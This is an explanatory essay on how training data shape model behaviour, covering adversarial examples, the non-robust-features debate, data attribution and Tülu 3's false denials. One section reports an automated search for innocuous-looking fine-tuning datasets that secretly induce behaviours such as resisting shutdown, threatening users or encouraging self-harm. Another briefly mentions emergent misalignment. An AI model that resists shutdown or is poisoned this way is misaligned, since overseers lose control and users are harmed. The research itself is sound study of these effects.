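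Changing the pretraining data tests more directly whether associations learned there cause the spread. Askin and colleagues varied how often the second answer appeared in pretraining in their artificial language. For the easiest task, the later spread to other topics stayed between 15% and 18%. For the hardest, it rose from about 7% to 15% as the second answer's share of the pretraining data rose from 32.5% to 100%. Seeing the second answer more often in pretraining can therefore increase the spread, but it mattered little for a task the model had learned well.

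A similar experiment with bird names would be more informative about language models. Researchers could pretrain two small models on the same 19th-century texts, but replace the old bird names with modern ones in one model's copy. Both models would learn to imitate 19th-century writing, but only one would have the old names in its pretraining data. If fine-tuning on the old names then made only that model write as if it were the 19th century, the cause would be the association it learned in pretraining.

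## What a named pattern leaves unexplained

An investigation usually ends with a name for the pattern, such as "formal wording" or "old bird names", but even an accurate name can leave a lot unexplained.

A single name may fit several patterns that coincide in the data. In the invented dataset from the first section, the formal prompts might also be the ones with rare verbs and no contractions. The developer's rewrites changed all of these together, so the 28-point effect is their combined effect. Suppose that adding rare verbs alone to plain requests raises the share answered with code by 26 points, and that removing contractions alone raises it by 1. Then the model relies mostly on rare verbs, and anyone guided by the name "formal wording" will wrongly expect code in reply to a formal letter without rare verbs.

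Researchers also can't tell from a name how far the behaviour will spread. "Insecure code" is a fair description of the examples Betley and colleagues used, but nobody could have predicted from it that the model fine-tuned on them would praise dictators, or how often.

Naming a pattern also doesn't explain why one model learned it and another didn't. BERT relied on more of the patterns in MNLI than RoBERTa did, although both had trained on the same sentence pairs. Knowing which examples matter doesn't explain such differences either. The most influential examples of bad advice differed from model to model, and nobody could find out why.

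Finally, a name may only restate the observation it is meant to explain. In a play by Molière, a candidate doctor explains that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. "Haiku rejects true sums because it has a habit of contradicting users" is almost as circular. A name is more useful if it implies something checkable beyond the original observation. Adversarial examples are a good test case, because researchers have argued since 2019 about whether a name for their cause explains them.

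### Patterns too faint to see

An adversarial example is an input altered very slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. With images, the alteration is usually too small for people to notice. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that the alterations often exploit real patterns in the data. These patterns predict the right label on new images, but a tiny change can reverse them. Many researchers had previously treated such errors as flaws in the network, caused for instance by fitting the training examples too closely.

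Their name for such a pattern is a non-robust feature. Let the label *y* be 1 or −1, and let *f*(*x*) be the value of a feature, centred on zero, in image *x*. The feature is useful if the average of *y*·*f*(*x*) is positive. It is non-robust if this average becomes negative once an attacker makes the worst small change δ to each image:

E[*y*·*f*(*x*)] > 0, but E[min over δ of *y*·*f*(*x* + δ)] < 0.

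An invented example shows how a pattern can be reliable, invisible and easy to reverse. Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection, consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose that every number is on average 0.01 above its usual value in pictures of cats and 0.01 below it in pictures of dogs, with independent random variation of about 0.1. A single number is almost useless for telling cats from dogs, but the mean of all 3,072 varies by only about 0.002 (0.1/√3072), so a classifier that uses the mean will nearly always be right. If an attacker lowers every number in a cat picture by 0.02, which is about 5 on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, the mean moves from 0.01 above its usual value to 0.01 below it, and the classifier labels the picture a dog.

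### Learning from wrong labels

Ilyas and colleagues tested their proposal as follows:

1. Train an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. Assign each training picture a new class, either at random or by a fixed rule that turns each class into another.
3. Alter the picture slightly until the network puts it in the new class.
4. Label it with the new class. To a person, the result is a picture of one thing with the name of another.
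5. Train a new network on these pictures only, and test it on normal pictures with correct labels.

They did the same with a version of ImageNet (a large photograph collection) that has only a few broad classes. The table shows the share of normal test pictures that the new networks classified correctly.

| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
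| Altered, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. With the fixed rule, a network that learned from what the pictures visibly show should do even worse, because if every training picture of a dog has the label "cat", the network will call normal dogs cats. The new network was right 43.7% of the time, so it must have learned largely from the alterations, and these must contain something that also predicts the label in normal pictures.

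The result could have counted against the proposal. If the alterations had exploited only quirks of the first network, the second should have learned nothing from them about normal pictures. The proposal also helps explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools others, since networks trained on similar data can pick up the same faint patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the altered pictures with fixed-rule labels. The designs that learned most from these pictures also tended to be fooled most often by the first network's adversarial examples. The proposal therefore explains more than a new name alone would, although nobody can point to the features in a picture and describe them.

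### Other explanations for the result

In August 2019, the journal *Distill* published several replies. One concern was that the alterations might slightly strengthen ordinary, visible features of the new class. To check this, Goh (2019, *Robust Feature Leakage*) trained a simple classifier on the altered pictures using only features that small changes can't reverse. With random labels, it got 23.5% of normal test pictures right, well above guessing, so visible features account for part of the 63.3%. With fixed-rule labels, it got 6.8% right, so the 43.7% is better evidence for non-robust features, even though it is lower than the 63.3%.

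Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a network can learn from wrong labels even when the pictures are unaltered. He trained a network briefly, had it label all 50,000 training pictures, and kept only the 18,768 it mislabelled. A new network trained only on these pictures and their wrong labels correctly classified 49.7% of normal test pictures. He attributes this to distillation, in which a model trained on another model's outputs picks up some of what that model learned. He also had a network that recognises handwritten digits label photographs of clothing. A new network trained on the clothing, with labels such as "8" for a dress, then recognised 91% of real digits. Subliminal learning, described six years later, appears related to this effect.

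Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, accept that the new network picks up the old one's features, but argue that this would not help with normal pictures unless those features were useful there. Their example is a half-trained network that labels a horse on a green background as a frog. The label is wrong, but a new network trained on it still learns a real association between green and frogs. On this reading, Wallace describes how the information reaches the new network, and Ilyas and colleagues describe what the information is, so the two accounts are mostly compatible.

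### Adversarial examples that teach nothing useful

The most serious challenge came from Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. A standard attack alters a picture to lower the target network's loss on the wrong class. Nakkiran added a second term to keep other networks right:

loss of the target network on the wrong class + average loss of ten other networks on the true class.

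A change that makes this sum small fools the target, while the other ten still classify the picture correctly. He then repeated the relabelling experiment with a rule that shifts every class to the next.

| | Standard attack | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fools the target network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Fools a newly trained network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Normal pictures that a network trained on the altered ones gets right | 23.7% | 2.5% |
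| Normal pictures that it puts in the next class along | 40.4% | 75.9% |

In the last row, the new network trained on Nakkiran's pictures recognised the visible objects and gave them the shifted labels, as expected from the training data. Both attacks fool the target almost every time, but only the standard attack produces pictures from which a new network can learn much that helps with normal pictures. The result also counts against distillation as a full explanation, because here too the labels match a trained network's answers, yet the new network learned almost nothing useful from them.

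Nakkiran gave another example, in which the data contain no faint patterns. Each picture is all black or all white, with a little noise in the pixels, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple brightness rule would withstand changes of up to 0.9 to every pixel. A network trained until it fitted nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones, failed on almost every test picture after changes of 0.01. When he stopped training after one pass through the data, the network resisted such attacks, so the weakness came from fitting the wrong labels.

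He also objected to the definition. Any robust feature *f* can be added to a quantity *g* that is zero in every natural picture but changes sharply when someone alters the picture slightly. The sum *f* + *g* predicts labels exactly as well as *f* does, but it is non-robust. By the definition, then, every dataset with robust features also has non-robust ones, so their presence can't explain why one network is vulnerable and another isn't. This objection doesn't undermine the relabelling experiment. An attack on *f* + *g* would change mainly *g*, which is useless on normal pictures, so a network trained on the results should not have done well on them. The experiment therefore supports the account much better than the definition does.

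Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had not meant to claim that all adversarial examples come from useful features, or that the dataset alone is responsible. Their reply is reasonable, and a revised version of their paper acknowledges other causes in a footnote that cites Nakkiran's construction. But a reader who learned only the name from the debate would miss both limits on the claim.

### Two causes with different remedies

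Researchers now debate how common each kind of adversarial example is. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues repeated both relabelling experiments in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026). Training on examples from standard attacks gave 62.0% test accuracy with random labels and 33.4% with a fixed rule, while examples from Nakkiran's attack gave 11.3% and 7.8%.

Crawford and colleagues then sorted adversarial examples by how much they changed the predictions of four other networks, which had the same design and training but different random seeds. If an alteration barely changes those predictions, they call it an adversarial bug. With alterations of at most 3 on the 0–255 scale, about 40% of successful attacks on an ordinary network were bugs by the loosest of their three thresholds. When the limit was 8, 0.2% were. The measure assumes that networks trained from different seeds learn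 much the same patterns from the data. A quirk that all five networks shared would count as a feature, so the true share of bugs could be higher.

The difference matters when choosing a remedy. Sharpness-aware minimisation is a training method that favours solutions that still work after small changes to the network's weights. It cut the share of bugs at strength 3 from about 40% to 16%. But attackers could still manipulate the patterns in the data with alterations no larger than before, whereas training on adversarial examples forced them to make alterations about four times as large. Sharpness-aware minimisation therefore doesn't seem to teach networks more robust features, contrary to what earlier researchers had suggested.

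Crawford and colleagues also re-examined an experiment in which Ilyas and colleagues had tried to remove the non-robust features. They rebuilt the training pictures to keep only what an attack-resistant network uses, then trained an ordinary network on them. At attack strength 8, the resistant network classified 61.6% of attacked pictures correctly, and the new one 2.0%. Most of the successful attacks on the new network exploited features rather than bugs. Crawford and colleagues conclude that the features a network learns depend on how it processes its input as well as on the task. If so, a description of the dataset isn't enough to predict what a given network will learn from it.

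This leaves room for processing artefacts, which fall between real patterns and random quirks. A processing artefact is a regular, repeatable pattern that arises from the way an instrument interacts with the world. For example, the pitch of a train's horn seems to drop as the train passes. A listener might wrongly think the horn itself has changed, but someone who knows the cause can use the drop to work out the train's speed. A faint pattern that a network uses could also be an artefact, one that helps it predict correctly on familiar pictures but misleads it on others. To decide whether to remove the artefact, tolerate it or make use of it, researchers have to know which kind it is and when it arises. The label "non-robust feature" doesn't specify either. Training networks of very different designs on the same pictures would help, because a pattern that only some designs pick up probably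 depends partly on how those designs process pictures.

### When a name and a source are enough

Murray and colleagues are more optimistic, at least about language models after post-training. They argue that many surprising behaviours are "not mysterious emergent phenomena" and reflect structure that developers unintentionally put into the data. In Tülu 3, the causes were often simple, such as an unnoticed correlation or a few examples standing in for a broad concept. The model's tendency to answer simple questions with fiction has an even simpler explanation. Its training data contain poor examples that answer plain prompts in a literary style, and developers can delete them without a theory of generalisation.

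Repairing a model does not seem to require explaining why it generalised as it did. In retraining tests on Tülu 3's false denials, Murray and colleagues weakened the behaviour by removing or balancing examples, without needing that explanation.

Their evidence gives weaker support to a general claim about surprising behaviour. They found simple causes only in the cases they managed to trace, and Haiku's trouble with arithmetic was not one of these. They traced behaviour only to example answers, and say that researchers have yet to study how reinforcement learning introduces or reshapes such habits. Repairs also deal with one fault at a time, so the developer who fixes the invention questions learns little about which fault the next dataset will cause. To find out before training, the developer would need to predict side effects.

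### Six thousand datasets with side effects

Ye and colleagues, at the research organisation Transluce and the University of California, Berkeley, set out to make such predictions testable. Earlier work had produced only dozens of datasets with surprising side effects, each found by accident or built by hand. They built an automated search that produced 6,575, covering eight behaviours:

- encouraging self-harm
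- treating drunk driving as normal
- threatening the user
- resisting being shut down
- answering as if in the 19th century
- losing composure under criticism
- favouring academic careers
- siding with a more advanced civilisation against humanity

Each dataset has about 150 prompts with answers. A good one has to meet three conditions, which language models scored. First, fine-tuning on it must make the behaviour more common. A judge scored the fine-tuned model's answers to 75–96 test prompts, and the average had to exceed the upper end of a 95% interval for the original model. Second, the dataset must resemble ordinary post-training data. A judge compared pairs of datasets and chose the more natural one. Third, a reader must not expect the effect. Other models read the dataset and tried to predict the behaviour, and the more of them failed, the more surprising the effect was.

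Most of the search used two methods. In one, a language model writes short descriptions of possible datasets, generates a dataset from each, and fine-tunes a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on it. The language model then edits the best descriptions to produce the next round. The other method trains a model to rewrite the answers in ordinary data and rewards it according to each rewritten example's estimated influence on the behaviour. Influence scores here help to create a side effect rather than trace one. Phantom transfer and logit-linear selection, described earlier, supplied further candidates.

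In one of the resulting datasets, the prompts are everyday questions unrelated to distress. After training on it, the model responds to criticism with repeated apologies. Three language models had to choose the dataset's effect from the list of eight, and all three chose wrong, as they did for 20% of the datasets in the collection.

The search could have exploited weaknesses in the judge it used, so Ye and colleagues had a stronger model re-score the results. Of 9,119 candidates, 72% passed. But the second judge scored the same stored answers, so this step can't catch a dataset that passed because of a lucky training run or sample. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that some effects disappear when they train again. Better evidence comes from five other models in the Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters. In all five, 72% of the datasets again made the behaviour more common.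 Among the datasets every automated reader had missed, only 53% did so, compared with 84% of those all the readers got right. The effects that are hardest to predict are therefore the most likely to depend on the model or to be flukes.

### What the forecasts were worth

The comparison with people, mentioned at the start, used 64 of the datasets. Twenty-five machine-learning researchers each guessed the effects of several datasets, choosing from the same list of eight. Four failed a check question with an obvious answer, leaving 21 researchers and 168 guesses. They saw ten examples from each dataset at first and could read the rest, but they spent a median of 2.6 minutes per dataset.

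Chance was 50% because most datasets cause more than one of the eight behaviours, and Ye and colleagues counted any that a dataset caused as correct. They had planned to accept only the behaviour the search targeted.

| | Researchers | GPT-5.6 Sol | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any behaviour that the dataset causes | 63% | 86% | 50% |
| Only the intended behaviour | 21% | 57% | 12.5% |

When the model missed the intended behaviour, it usually answered "resisting shutdown", which 67% of the datasets in the study cause. Most of its other correct answers came from this guess. Someone who always gave that answer, without opening a single dataset, would have done slightly better than the researchers. The second row is therefore the fairer measure of skill. By that measure the model still did far better than chance or people, so the examples must contain information about their effects that most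 readers don't see.

A forecast can be accurate without explaining anything. People made useful tide tables long before Newton explained the tides by gravity. The predictor may have found a general rule about how the effects of training spread, or it may be matching each dataset to similar published cases. Its accuracy on unaltered datasets doesn't show which. A developer could learn more by asking it for forecasts on pairs of datasets that differ in one respect, such as the tone of the answers, and then training a model on each. If the forecasts matched the results over many such pairs, the predictor would have captured what matters in the data, but someone would still have to work out what that was.

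Prediction is most useful for testing accounts that people already understand. Each rival account of emergent misalignment implies something about which datasets will have which effects, and Ye and colleagues published their collection partly so that others could compare such theories. An account that predicts no better than always guessing "resisting shutdown" has explained very little. One that predicts well will have been tested only on small, artificial datasets and single exchanges, and may still fail on the much larger mixtures that developers use.

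### Learning why an example matters

If a pattern's name is only a hypothesis, it needs a test. In *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) propose one for explanations in training data attribution. They argue that a ranking of documents is useful only for the training run it describes, because data that taught a model something may add little once the model has learned it. An explanation of why those documents mattered could help choose data for other runs. It would pass their test if it led to better choices of new data than less compute-intensive methods do with the same total computing budget. They report no new experiments.

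Coalson and colleagues scored the pretraining documents of a small language model to trace the source of its toxic output. Removing the 10% of documents with the highest scores reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half reduced it by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. The label "toxic documents" was too coarse, because the scores mixed together toxic passages, stray unusual tokens in harmless text, and common function words that the documents merely shared with the test prompts. When the researchers separated these and penalised about 2% of tokens during training, toxicity fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its previous level, with little loss of fluency.

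Even this success doesn't fully confirm the explanation. Matlin and colleagues point out that a change to the data can help even if the reason for making it was wrong. Coalson and colleagues tested larger models on the same text collection, so their results don't show whether the property they identified would pick out the right tokens in a different collection.

### A standard for a finished account

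A complete account of a behaviour should meet five requirements. The table applies them to Tülu 3's denials of true inventions, one of the best-documented cases.

| Requirement | Suitable evidence | Tülu 3's false denials |
|---|---|---|
| The model relies on the pattern | The behaviour changes when only the pattern changes | They occur with "When did X invent Y?"; asking the same thing in other words would show how much depends on this form |
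| The source is right | Retraining with the examples removed or altered, with controls | Strong: the rate rises and falls with the number of denials in the data |
| The origin is known | Records of how the pattern got into the examples | Fairly clear: the prompts were there to teach the rejection of false premises, which takes no true inventions |
| The account predicts the scope | Forecasts on new cases, written down before the test | Needs a forecast, for example on whether the model also denies who wrote a famous book |
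| Rival accounts fail | A test on which the rivals disagree | Partial: the rest of CoCoNot also raises the rate, so a general habit of contradiction may be involved |

Not every investigation has to meet all five. A developer who wants to remove the false denials can stop once retraining has confirmed the source. Someone who wants to keep them from coming back in the next dataset also needs to find the origin. Anyone who claims to know what else the model will deny needs to have predicted it.

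Researchers have to make the forecast before the test because it is easy to change a name afterwards to fit the result. If Tülu 3 denied that Jane Austen wrote *Emma*, they could quietly broaden "it denies inventions" to "it denies achievements". If it didn't, the narrower name would seem to have been right all along. The two names imply different results for Austen, so a forecast made in advance would also test them against each other.
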